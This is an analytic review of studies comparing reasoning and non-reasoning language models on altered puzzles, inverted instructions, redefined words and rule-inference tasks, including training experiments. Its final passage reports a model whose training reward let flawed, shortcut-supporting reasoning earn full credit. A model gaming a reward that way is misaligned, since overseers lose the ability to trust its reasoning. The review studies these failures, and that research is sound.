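Reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning ones in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which also changed the rules of familiar games. The models read only records of play from chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and had to work out and state the rules themselves. Some rules were normal, and others were special, such as a poker rule that five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind.

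A mistake means something different when a model has to infer the rule from examples. Suppose that the hand 2, 3, 5, 7, jack beats three eights. This result doesn't fit normal poker. It fits the prime rule, with the jack as 11, but it also fits "five different ranks beat three of a kind" and "a hand with a jack wins". The model has to choose among many such rules, and with few examples it can reasonably use its expectations about card games to do so. Once a prompt states the rule, those expectations should no longer affect the answer. A model could therefore be poor at guessing hidden rules and still follow every rule it is given, or the other way round.

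Jin and colleagues compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2 with the reasoning models o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini. GPT-4o judged whether each proposed rule matched the real one, and human judges agreed with its verdicts on all 100 of the o3 answers they checked. Most models identified over 90% of the normal rules. On one special chess rule, in which a piece moves in a straight line and then shifts two squares vertically, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The gaps were similar in the other games.

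In one poker example, GPT-4o's tentative explanation involved prime numbers. After thinking for more than two and a half minutes, o3 incorrectly inferred that hands with more distinct ranks win and that ties follow normal poker. This was a reasonable guess from a single hand.

The pairs of models are poorly matched. The R1 in this test has 32 billion parameters, so it is one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and V3, the model it is compared with, is many times larger. QwQ also has 32 billion parameters, and the Grok model is a mini version. Only the o3 and GPT-4o pair has a reasoning model that isn't obviously small, and those two also differ in much more than reasoning training.

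The most common error in R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini was unsuitable arithmetic, such as treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers, which doesn't look like a return to the usual rules. It made up 40% to 61% of failures, depending on the game and model. This may be a habit from training on maths problems, much as some reasoning models turn everyday arguments into formal logic, but the study didn't compare training methods, so it can't confirm this.

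Jin and colleagues use a simple equation to explain how more steps can make an answer worse. Let e be the error in the model's current belief, γ the weight it gives to the next step, α how well that step is aimed at the right answer, and ε random noise. Then

new e = (1 − γα) × old e − γε.

Each step shrinks the old error if α is positive and enlarges it if α is negative, which happens when the model generates a misleading question. Mistakes in answering the question, including the unsuitable arithmetic, count as noise. The equation describes how a chain could go wrong, but it doesn't give the value of α in a real chain.

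The reasoning models improved when the prompt specified how to break down the task, gave worked examples without arithmetic and limited the output to 1,000 tokens. Their accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice rose by 20–40%, and they then overtook the non-reasoning models in most games. At least part of their deficit therefore came from how they used their chains of thought, which a prompt can change without further training.

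## Altered puzzles and instructions that contradict trained habits

Well-known maths problems and puzzles make strong surface templates because many texts contain their solutions. If a tester changes one condition so that the usual solution no longer applies, a long chain of thought may make errors more likely by giving the model more chances to return to the familiar problem.

### Rabbits that cannot breed

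Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered maths problems and famous puzzles in this way. One of the puzzles is Fibonacci's question about how fast rabbits multiply. In the usual version, a newborn pair needs a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. All of last month's pairs are still there, and every pair that was alive two months ago has just produced a new one. The number of pairs in month n is therefore

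F(n) = F(n − 1) + F(n − 2),

which gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile. There are no births, so the second term disappears and the answer is one pair in every month.

A non-reasoning model answered correctly. A reasoning model's output described the literal reading as trivial, changed "permanently infertile" to "temporarily infertile", and went back to the usual sequence.

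Jang and colleagues call this reasoning rigidity and describe three forms of it. In interpretation overload, the model keeps producing alternative readings of a plain condition, as it did with the rabbits, and sometimes switches between them halfway through. In input distrust, the model treats an unusual condition as a typo or a translation mistake. When one prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, the model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In partial instruction attention, the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more conspicuous ones. This may be why a model treated z as a complex number in a maths problem that defined it as a positive real number.

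### Reasoning models and their counterparts

The full test has 164 altered problems. Thirty-four come from AIME, a hard American maths competition, and 50 from the hardest level of MATH500, a standard collection of maths problems. The other 80 are puzzles based on ten well-known ideas. The next table gives accuracy on the altered problems, first for the non-reasoning version and then for the reasoning version. The Qwen3, Gemini and Claude rows compare the same model with thinking off and on.

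| Models | Altered puzzles | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 30.2% → 38.4% | 45.8% → 42.5% | 40.9% → 34.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% → 37.2% | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% → 38.0% | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.0% → 50.6% | 45.6% → 39.7% | 47.0% → 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% → 65.6% | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% |
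| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% → 52.8% | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% |

The reasoning version did worse in 17 of these 18 comparisons. Many of the differences are small, though, and the margins of error on the AIME problems are mostly around 7 points. The losses are clear only for both Qwen3 models on all three sets and for Claude on the puzzles. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemini's puzzle score.

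Every prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the non-reasoning versions used a chain of thought too. The table therefore compares short chains produced by prompting with long chains learned in training.

Jang and colleagues rely mainly on a different score, which counts only the responses that show an understanding of the altered condition. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, checks whether any part of a response's first 15 paragraphs resembles the correct solution. This is meant to separate rigidity from misunderstanding, but plain accuracy is safer for comparing models, because the filter selects a different set of responses for each model and can reverse their ranking. QwQ got more of the altered puzzles right than Qwen2.5 did, yet it scores slightly lower on the filtered measure, at 39.1% against 40.9%.

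With thinking on, the judge found that Qwen3-32B seemed to understand the altered puzzle in 96.3% of its responses, but the model answered only 37.2% correctly. With thinking off, it seemed to understand less often, at 84.2%, but was right much more often. If the judge is roughly reliable, the model usually started on the right problem and later stopped working on it.

### How much the answer keys matter

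The maths results depend on answer keys that look shaky. GPT-4o mini invented the new conditions, o4-mini checked them, and a person reviewed the problems that were left. Of the six maths problems that the paper prints as samples, three have faults. One asks for the solutions of

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2,

and its key gives 3 and −1. But at x = −1 the left side is 0/0, so 3 is the only solution. A hasty model that multiplies out the fraction and factors the result would match the key, while one that checks its solutions would lose the point.

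Another problem asks for the smallest positive value of a certain fraction that uses each of the numbers from 1 to 9 once. The answer key gives 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6) / (7 × 8 × 9) meets the conditions and equals 1/84. The remaining faulty problem asks for the minimum of a sum that has no minimum, because one of its terms must be greater than 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Three problems are too few to estimate the error rate for all 84, but they show that a wrong answer key can penalise careful work, which could explain part of the reasoning models' deficit on the maths sets. The puzzles are more trustworthy because their answers are simple. One of them asks how to measure three gallons with a set of jugs that includes a three-gallon jug. But the 80 puzzles are variations on ten ideas, so they are not independent tests, and a model stuck on two or three famous puzzles could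 lose a large part of its score.

### Cutting the chain short

To test the effect of chain-of-thought length, Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after a fixed number of thinking tokens and made it answer immediately. They did this for both the altered and the original AIME problems.

| Thinking limit | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
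| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No forced stop | 29.6% | 72.8% |

More thinking steadily raised accuracy on the original problems and lowered it on the altered ones. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the model did better on the altered problems, as expected if the new conditions made them easier. Without a forced stop, it scored 43 points higher on the originals than on the altered ones. On the MATH500 problems, accuracy also rose from 68.0% to 85.5% on the originals and fell from 42.0% to 30.6% on the altered versions.

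This is better evidence than the comparison between models because only the length of the chain changes, but the answer keys are still in doubt. The drop on the altered AIME problems is about 7 of 34, and if a few keys list hasty answers as correct, that would explain some of it.

Longer thinking also helped one model. When Jang and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% to 38.5%. On the altered AIME problems, its accuracy was 19.1% at low effort, 25.0% at medium and 22.8% at high.

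Jang and colleagues recovered some of Qwen3-32B's losses by adding a hint to the prompt that told the model to take the problem as written. They tried three wordings, which raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. The most effective wording did not reduce accuracy on the original problems, which was 75.7% with the hint and 72.8% without it. Some of the errors therefore seem to come from uncertainty about what the user meant, which an instruction can resolve.

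The researchers compared each paragraph of a reasoning chain with the standard solution and with the correct solution to the altered problem to find where the chain went wrong. Their contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are more similar to the standard solution than to the correct one. Accuracy hardly changed up to a ratio of about 40% and then fell sharply. In the reasoning models, chains that led to wrong answers grew more similar to the standard solution as they went on, while non-reasoning models showed no consistent trend. The measure is crude because a paragraph that considers the usual method in order to reject it also resembles the standard solution. That may be why moderate ratios had so little effect on accuracy.

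### The same easy puzzle in other words

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a useful control in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They edited 97 well-known puzzles by hand to make the answers obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

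They can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For one colour to take over, the other two counts must both reach zero, which makes their difference zero. That is possible only if two of the starting counts differ by a multiple of 3, and here the differences are 2, 2 and 4.

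The simplified version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it repeated the argument about multiples of 3 and found that the argument no longer ruled the outcome out. That doesn't prove the outcome can happen, and o1 never mentioned the pairing. An accuracy score doesn't detect this kind of template use because the final answer is right.

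All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the simplified puzzles than on the originals. The drop ranged from 13 points for o3 to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers also checked eight models' solutions for material that belonged only to the original puzzle. They found it in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and in 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer with almost exactly the original solution, compared with 14 cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran without thinking.

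Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the simplified puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the story. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third club whenever fans of two different clubs meet. A model that solves the fan version but not the chameleon version can evidently do the reasoning, so the familiar wording must be misleading it. The last column below shows accuracy on the reworded puzzles minus accuracy on the simplified ones.

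| Model | Reasoning | Original | Simplified | Simplified and reworded | Cost of familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 58% | 33% | 52% | 19 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 67% | 53% | 70% | 17 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 52% | 41% | 50% | 9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 67% | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 66% | 36% | 48% | 12 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 72% | 55% | 66% | 11 points |
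| o1 | Yes | 77% | 50% | 59% | 9 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 80% | 67% | 73% | 6 points |
| o3 | Yes | 73% | 75% | 80% | 5 points |

The familiar wording lowered the reasoning models' scores by 9 points on average and the other models' scores by 13. This difference is small, since each of the 64 puzzles is worth 1.6 points, but it doesn't suggest that the reasoning models were more influenced by the original puzzles.

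The closest pair in the table is Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version. The Thinking version scored 17 points lower on the simplified puzzles and 22 points lower on the reworded ones, where memorization could play much less of a part. Something other than the template made it worse at easy problems, perhaps a habit of overcomplicating them, so the 17-point drop is not clear evidence of rigidity. Jang and colleagues had no reworded version of their puzzles, so part of the Qwen3 losses could have the same cause.

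Both studies tested models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, several generations ago. Even among the models Malek and colleagues tested, newer ones generally did better, and o3 almost closed the gap. The results are evidence about early reasoning models, and most of the large losses came from one family, Qwen3.

### Orders to break a convention

Besides changing a fact inside a puzzle, researchers can directly instruct a model to do something its training discouraged. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) takes habits that annotators build into training examples, such as correct answers, tidy formatting and commented code, and tests models with instructions that require the opposite. The benchmark has 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models grade the responses, and after the researchers tuned these graders, they agreed with human experts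 98% of the time.

Reasoning models generally scored higher. The table compares the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B on the eight types of instruction.

| Type of instruction | English, Instruct → Thinking | Chinese, Instruct → Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong answers | 21.9% → 58.4% | 20.4% → 94.6% |
| Unconventional formatting | 21.7% → 57.9% | 38.7% → 69.0% |
| Intentional flaws in a text | 35.7% → 56.6% | 25.6% → 71.3% |
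| Counterfactual answers | 51.9% → 68.5% | 50.0% → 67.3% |
| Instructions changed midway | 59.3% → 64.8% | 55.6% → 80.9% |
| Code without comments | 85.4% → 79.7% | 70.7% → 82.9% |
| Instructional induction | 46.8% → 40.3% | 57.6% → 63.2% |
| Question correction | 34.8% → 5.9% | 45.2% → 17.0% |
| All types | 40.3% → 54.2% | 43.3% → 70.6% |

The gains are large where the instruction openly asks for unusual output, such as a wrong answer or advice without lists and paragraph breaks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the chance to plan, draft and check a response before giving it, but they take this explanation from earlier research and didn't look for evidence of it in the reasoning chains. They also compared thinking and non-thinking settings of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, and thinking did best there too.

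Question correction is the exception. These prompts contain a faulty question, and the model has to correct it instead of answering as if it were sound. The Thinking version did far worse than the Instruct version in both languages. The smaller Qwen3-30B shows the same pattern, with the Instruct version scoring 27.0% in English and the Thinking version 11.1%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 18.5%, against 37.8% for V3. As in the rabbit puzzle, the question departs from the usual form, and the model answers the usual version instead. Reasoning training doesn't always cause this failure, since GPT-5 scored 60.0% and gpt-oss-120b 65.9% on the English prompts.

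The Thinking version almost always failed on one type of prompt, but the average over all types hides this. That average rose from 40.3% to 54.2%, which on its own would suggest that the Thinking version was better at going against its training.

### Ordinary constraints and inverted ones

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that chains of thought lower accuracy on ordinary instructions, such as limits on length or format. The same pair of models can show both this loss and the gains on *Inverse IFEval*. Zhang and colleagues ranked a group of models on *Inverse IFEval*, their own benchmark, and on IFEval, which consists of ordinary instructions that a program can check. On IFEval, the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B came 5th and the Thinking version 10th. On *Inverse IFEval*, the Instruct version dropped to 13th in the paper's chart (15th in its text), and the Thinking version rose to 8th.

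The results probably differ because the two tests leave different amounts of room for improvement. Ordinary constraints are common in training examples, so a direct answer usually satisfies them. A chain of thought can add little, and it puts a long stretch of text about the content between the instruction and the answer, which makes a small requirement easier to miss. With an inverted instruction, a direct answer usually fails, so even an unreliable chain can help. The table partly supports this explanation. On English prompts for code without comments, the Instruct model already scored 85.4% and the Thinking version scored lower, while the score for unconventional formatting started at 21.7% and rose by 36 points. Question correction doesn't fit, because its score started low and still fell.

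The results probably differ from those on the altered puzzles because of how the unusual requirement appears. "Give a wrong answer" is an explicit order about the output, whereas "permanently infertile" is a detail in the middle of a story that a model can easily mistake for a slip. The long solution to Fibonacci's puzzle is also part of the template, since training examples contain many worked solutions for a chain to copy, but they contain few chains that argue for putting advice in bullet points.

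### A word meaning to use or ignore

The clearest reversal of an instruction is in a translation test by Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, which gave 150 familiar Mandarin nouns new English meanings. A prompt might define the word for "programmer" as "apple", then ask the model to translate a sentence about becoming a programmer or one about programmers that are ripe enough to eat. Each definition came with five introductions. One told the model to use the definition even if it conflicted with standard Mandarin, and another told it to rely on its knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any newly created rule. The correct translation of the same sentence, with the same definition, therefore depends on the instruction.

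With reasoning off, seven of the nine models used the word's new meaning more than half the time, even when the prompt told them to ignore it. Their habit here was evidently to follow any definition in the prompt rather than to use the word's familiar meaning.

The researchers then turned reasoning on in three models. The Qwen models' figures under the "ignore" instruction can be calculated from the published totals. These totals give an average for the two models with thinking off and a minimum for each with thinking on.

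| Model | Reasoning | New meaning used when told to ignore it | New meaning used over all five introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 29.1% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 0% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | about 68%, averaged with Qwen3-32B | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | at least 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | about 68%, averaged with Qwen3-8B | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | at least 97.7% | 99.6% |

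With reasoning, GPT-5.5 gave the familiar meaning in 97.0% of the "ignore" prompts and the new meaning in over 99% of the others. These rates imply that it answered both prompts correctly in at least 96% of the pairs that combine the "use" and "ignore" instructions, up from about 67% without reasoning. Most of the errors without reasoning came from sentences in which the familiar meaning made no sense. GPT-5.5 used the new meaning in 55.8% of those sentences, compared with 2.3% of the sentences where the familiar meaning made sense.

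By contrast, thinking raised the Qwen models' use of the new meaning under the "ignore" instruction by at least 27 points on average. With thinking on, their joint accuracy is at most about 7% for the 8B model and 2% for the 32B model. If the test had contained only the "use" instruction, all three models would have seemed to follow the prompt nearly perfectly.

The wording of the "ignore" prompt may be partly responsible. It tells the model to disregard new rules and then immediately states one, which is odd and could make the definition's purpose unclear. The definition is also the last and most specific part of the prompt before the sentence to translate, and in partial instruction attention, models tend to follow that part. Position mattered with reasoning off. The nine models used the new meaning 61.9% of the time when two copies of the definition were in the middle of the "ignore" prompt,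 and 77.8% when one copy was at the start and one at the end. But GPT-5.5 with reasoning had no trouble with the standard prompt, so the instruction is clear enough to follow. Wu and colleagues point out that the models also differ in how they reason and in how much output they were allowed, so the study can't show which difference matters.

Qwen3-32B took both the puzzle test and the translation test, and its results seem to conflict. With thinking on, it lost 30 points on the altered puzzles, often because it ignored an odd condition and relied on what it had learned. In the translations, it accepted an odd definition over what it had learned almost every time. Thinking therefore can't simply have strengthened its prior knowledge. In a long chain of thought, the model may settle early on a main task, such as solving the famous puzzle or applying the definition, and then lose track of the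 phrase that qualifies it. The word "permanently" and the instruction to ignore the definition are both such phrases.

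## Experiments that train the same base model in different ways

Turning thinking on and off in a finished model such as Qwen3-32B shows what its chain of thought does, but not how the model came to use it that way, because both settings share one training history. To study the training, researchers can train copies of one base model differently. The copies start with identical weights, so they have the same knowledge and templates. If one copy later follows changed rules more often than another, the cause must be the training or chance variation between runs. With two released models, the cause could also be their size, the text they learned from or anything else their makers did differently.

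Training runs that start from the same base model can still differ in several ways. The model may learn by imitating worked solutions or by being rewarded for its own correct answers. It may write a chain of thought or answer directly. The rules in its training examples may stay the same or vary between examples. An experiment can attribute an effect to one of these differences only if it holds the others fixed.

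### Copied chains and rewarded chains

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared training by copying with training by reward on small programs that use a hidden number. In one program, the hidden number r is between 2 and 8. If the input x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the input 16 gave 19, and the question is what the input 10 would have given with the same r. The model has to work backwards to r = 3, the only value that gives 19, and then forwards to 3 − 10 = −7.

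This experiment tests whether practice on one type of program helps the model with other types or only teaches it a template for the first. The program is the rule here, and the experiment does not reverse it.

The experiments started from Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained them only on programs with simple if-else branches. One copy of each model learned to reproduce chains of thought that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger reasoning model, had written for 5,500 questions. Another copy was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. This copy wrote its own chains of thought and received a reward when its final answer was exactly right. If a question had more than one possible answer, the model had to give all of them.

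| Model | Training | Simple if-else | Longer if-else | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 5.3% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 1.5B | Copied chains | 44.4% | 32.0% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| 1.5B | Reward | 20.2% | 39.6% | 25.2% | 4.2% |
| 7B | None | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| 7B | Copied chains | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| 7B | Reward | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

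The contrast is clearest in the smallest model, which gained far more from copying than from reward on familiar programs, but more from reward on all three unfamiliar kinds. The paper's abstract reports that copying lowers accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. In the detailed results for code, copying did so only on while loops and only in the two larger models, by about a point or less. It still helped with longer branches and extra hidden numbers.

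The difference was clearer on word problems. A typical problem gives the total for six catering trays, including an unstated fee per tray, and asks for the total for eleven. Models trained with rewards improved at every size, even though they had trained only on code, while those trained by copying did not improve.

Vashishtha and colleagues also had o4-mini rate the chains of thought. On unfamiliar programs, the rewarded models generally kept to the plan of working backwards and then forwards, and many of their errors were in the arithmetic. The copying models more often abandoned the plan, for instance by assuming a value for r. Chains that started by trying every value of r got the lowest mark for planning, which is somewhat unfair because that approach is valid. The rewarded models had little room for it in training, where their responses were limited to 2,000 tokens.

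Copying can generalise better than this. The model that supplied the chains also learned by copying, since DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on R1's output, and it solved 63.1% of the while-loop questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters, solved 6.2%. The poor generalisation may therefore come more from the narrow set of 5,500 if-else questions than from copying itself. The amount of training also differed. The rewarded models wrote 576,000 responses (1,500 steps, with 16 questions per step and 24 responses per question), while the copying models went through their chains twice.

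Both groups wrote a chain of thought, so its presence can't explain the difference. The experiment compares two ways of learning to write one.

### Thinking and labels in questions about beliefs

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had some of their trained models answer questions about characters' beliefs without a reasoning chain, to measure what the chain itself contributes. In one story, Sophie sees an onion in a box and leaves the room, and Frank then moves it. Sophie should still believe the onion is in the box.

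Copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (or, for some tests, a closely related vision-language version) were trained in three ways. With label-only training, the model learned to produce only the correct answer. With thinking and reward, it wrote out its reasoning first and was rewarded for a correct answer and the required format. With reward alone, it had to answer immediately. The questions came from OpenToM, a collection of stories, and ToMATO, a collection of conversations.

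To create the changed versions, GPT-5 edited a decisive detail, such as changing "likes" to "dislikes", so that the correct answer flipped. This resembles a test that reverses a rule, except that a fact changes and the rule stays the same.

| Training | OpenToM | OpenToM, fact changed | ToMATO | ToMATO, fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 46.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% |
| Labels only | 83.1% | 66.0% | 87.9% | 73.8% |
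| Reward, no thinking | 78.7% | – | 87.1% | – |
| Reward and thinking | 89.1% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 85.3% |

Label-only training improved accuracy on the changed stories but left gaps of 17 and 14 points, which the untrained model didn't have. The model had evidently learned, in part, a template for the original stories. Training with thinking and reward left gaps of 8 and 5 points. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to edits that left the correct answer unclear.

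They also report a score for consistency, but they calculate it from the two accuracies instead of counting which answers flipped. If S is the original accuracy and R the accuracy after the change, the score is

(S + R − 1) / S.

For OpenToM, this gives 0.59 for the label-only model and 0.79 for the model trained with thinking and reward. The numerator is the lowest possible joint accuracy, and the smaller of S and R is the highest. Joint accuracy on OpenToM is therefore 49–66% for the label-only model and 70–81% for the thinking model. On ToMATO, the ranges are 62–74% and 75–85%, respectively. The ranges don't overlap on either dataset, so the thinking model has higher joint accuracy on both, provided that S and R were measured on the same questions.

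That advantage has several possible causes. The label-only model had no chain of thought, learned from fixed answers instead of a reward, and was trained at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 20 times lower. Zhong and colleagues chose labels so that neither method would need written reasoning as training data. This makes the comparison fair in terms of the data each method needs, but it leaves out supervised training on chains of thought, which Vashishtha and colleagues tested.

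The model trained with reward but no thinking did slightly worse than the label-only model on both collections, so the reward alone gave no advantage. Adding thinking to the reward raised accuracy by 10.4 points on OpenToM and 2.9 on ToMATO. More than half of the OpenToM gain came from one of its seven question types, questions about a character's attitude. On those questions, the model without thinking stayed at the untrained level of 36%, while the thinking model reached 76%.

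These figures are good evidence that the chain matters for ordinary accuracy. But the model trained with reward and no thinking wasn't tested on the changed stories, so the smaller gap after a reversal could come from the chain alone or from the combination of chain and reward.

### A new order of operations

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems with rules that contradict what the models had learned earlier. They trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite test problems, replacing a standard rule with an invented one that the new problem stated explicitly. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 64.2% on the ordinary problems to 36.0% on the altered ones, and the 7B model's fell from 74.8% to 41.2%.

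One altered problem says that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. It asks for the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the usual order, the multiplication in the numerator comes first:

(3 × 0 − 2) / (0 − 2) = −2 / −2 = 1.

Under the new order, the subtraction comes first:

3 × (0 − 2) / (0 − 2) = −6 / −2 = 3.

The model followed the usual order and answered 1. The example is ambiguous, though, because someone following the new order could treat "3x" as a single quantity and also get 1. Writing "3 × x" would fix this.

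A clearer error came from a problem that changed the rule for counting divisors. To count the divisors of 12, one normally factors it as 2² × 3¹, adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. The altered problem defined the number of divisors as the sum of those results, 3 + 2 = 5. The model factored 12 correctly but still multiplied the results instead of adding them.

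These failures are evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers is enough to make a model follow unfamiliar rules. They don't show that reinforcement learning made the models worse at following such rules, because Chen and colleagues report no results for the untrained models on the altered problems. The habit probably predates the training, since reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's accuracy on the ordinary MATH test only from 68.8% to 74.0%, and a tenth of the training problems was enough to reach 73.6%. The training also didn't discourage the habit, because all the original problems use standard mathematics, where following the habit earns the same reward as following the stated rule.

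Flaws in the altered problems may account for some of the drop. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain losses of 28 and 34 points. However, the reported check doesn't cover whether the answer key was right. In one published example, the problem defines speed as time divided by distance, but the key gives the answer in kilometres per hour instead of hours per kilometre.

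The supervised runs in the same study are weak baselines. Training the 7B model on questions and answers cut its MATH accuracy from 68.8% to 23.6%, and training it on another model's chains of thought cut it to 42.0%. Reinforcement learning did much better than either, but so did the original model with no further training. These runs are therefore little evidence of what a good supervised method could achieve.

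### Varied rules without a chain of thought

All the problems in MATH share the standard rules, so a model can learn to solve them without checking which rules apply. Lai and colleagues trained on data in which the rule matters. Their small Qwen model, with 2 billion parameters, saw a rule and some numbers and had to choose an answer letter directly. In the simplest version, the rule is a formula and the answer is "yes" if its value is above zero. Two rules and two sets of numbers make one group of four questions:

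| x, y, z | (x × y) + max(y, z) | (x × y) − (y − z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −8, 0 | 0, so no | 8, so yes |
| 0, 6, −10 | 6, so yes | −16, so no |

Each training set used only eight rules, none of which appeared in the test. Most training questions applied all eight rules to the same numbers, so the model saw many cases in which only the rule could explain a different answer.

Training raised accuracy on single questions by 19 points and the share of fully correct groups from 0.5% to 13.2%. In an earlier run of the experiment, the untrained model kept its answer in 75.5% of the cases where a change of rule should have changed it, compared with 35.4% after training. So training on examples alone, without a chain of thought or reinforcement learning, can make a model considerably more sensitive to the rule. But a model can change its answer and still be wrong, and the trained model got both answers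 right in only 35.9% of these pairs.

The gains were also uneven. For each new rule, Lai and colleagues found the training rule that most often gives the same answers. They split the test questions by whether this nearest training rule gives the right answer. The table shows accuracy before and after training for two sets of training rules.

| Training rules | Nearest rule gives the right answer | Nearest rule gives the wrong answer |
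|---|---|---|
| First set | 40.8% → 70.9% | 34.5% → 32.1% |
| Second set | 42.5% → 70.7% | 31.1% → 43.7% |

This is somewhat like a polarity test in which the nearest training rule is the template. The difference between the columns grew from 6 to 39 points with the first set and from 11 to 27 with the second. The columns contain different questions, so difficulty may account for some of the difference, but it wouldn't easily explain why the difference grew so much. The model seems to have learned to apply familiar rules even when the prompt stated a different one.

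With the second set, accuracy also rose by 12.6 points where the nearest rule was wrong. Copying that rule can't explain the gain, though copying a different training rule might. In the hardest groups, where the nearest rule was wrong on all four questions, accuracy rose only from 21.4% to 22.8%, and all four answers were correct in only 1.4% of the groups. That small rise is the average of a 6-point loss with one training set and a 9-point gain with the other, each measured on fewer than 40 groups.

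Eight rules may be too few to teach a model to read whatever rule it is given. The experiment also has no group trained on a single fixed rule, so it can't separate the effect of varying the rules from the effect of the rest of the training. The *Baba Is You* study came closer to that control by comparing training on contradictory rules with standard fine-tuning, and its model solved more of the odd levels after training on contradictory rules. The image guardrails trained on changing policies also did well without a chain of thought.

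### The same methods on different data

The comparisons in these four experiments isolate different things:

| Comparison | What differs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or rewarded chains, on programs | How the model learns its chain, and how much it practises | Base model, type of program, use of a chain |
| Reward with or without thinking, on beliefs | The chain of thought and an added reward for its format | Base model, questions, reward for a correct answer |
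| Labels or thinking with reward, on beliefs | The chain, the reward and the learning rate | Base model, questions |
| Ordinary or altered mathematics | The rules in the test | The trained model |
| Before or after training, on formulas | All the training, including its varied rules | Base model, absence of a chain |

Unlike these comparisons, a further experiment by Zhong and colleagues changed the training data while keeping the methods the same. They applied their three methods to ExploreToM, a collection of belief questions with shortcuts. If a question asks about a room, the answer is nearly always the only room that the story mentions or emphasises. If it asks about a container, the last one mentioned is usually right. These two shortcuts, which don't depend on what the characters know, give the correct answer to 87% of the questions.

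After training on ExploreToM, the 7B model scored 95.8% with labels, 96.1% with reward alone and 94.3% with thinking and reward. Thinking had been the best method on OpenToM, but here it was slightly the worst. On Hi-ToM, a separate set of belief questions outside the training data, all three methods lowered the model's score by almost the same amount, from 43.6% before training to between 34.0% and 35.3%. Hi-ToM has a strong shortcut of its own, so it isn't a clean test of reasoning.

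Language-model judges also rated the thinking model's chains of thought as less logically consistent after training, at 1.0 out of 10 compared with 4.5 before. The reward depended on the format and the final answer, so a chain that supported the shortcut with bad reasoning received as much reward as a sound one.

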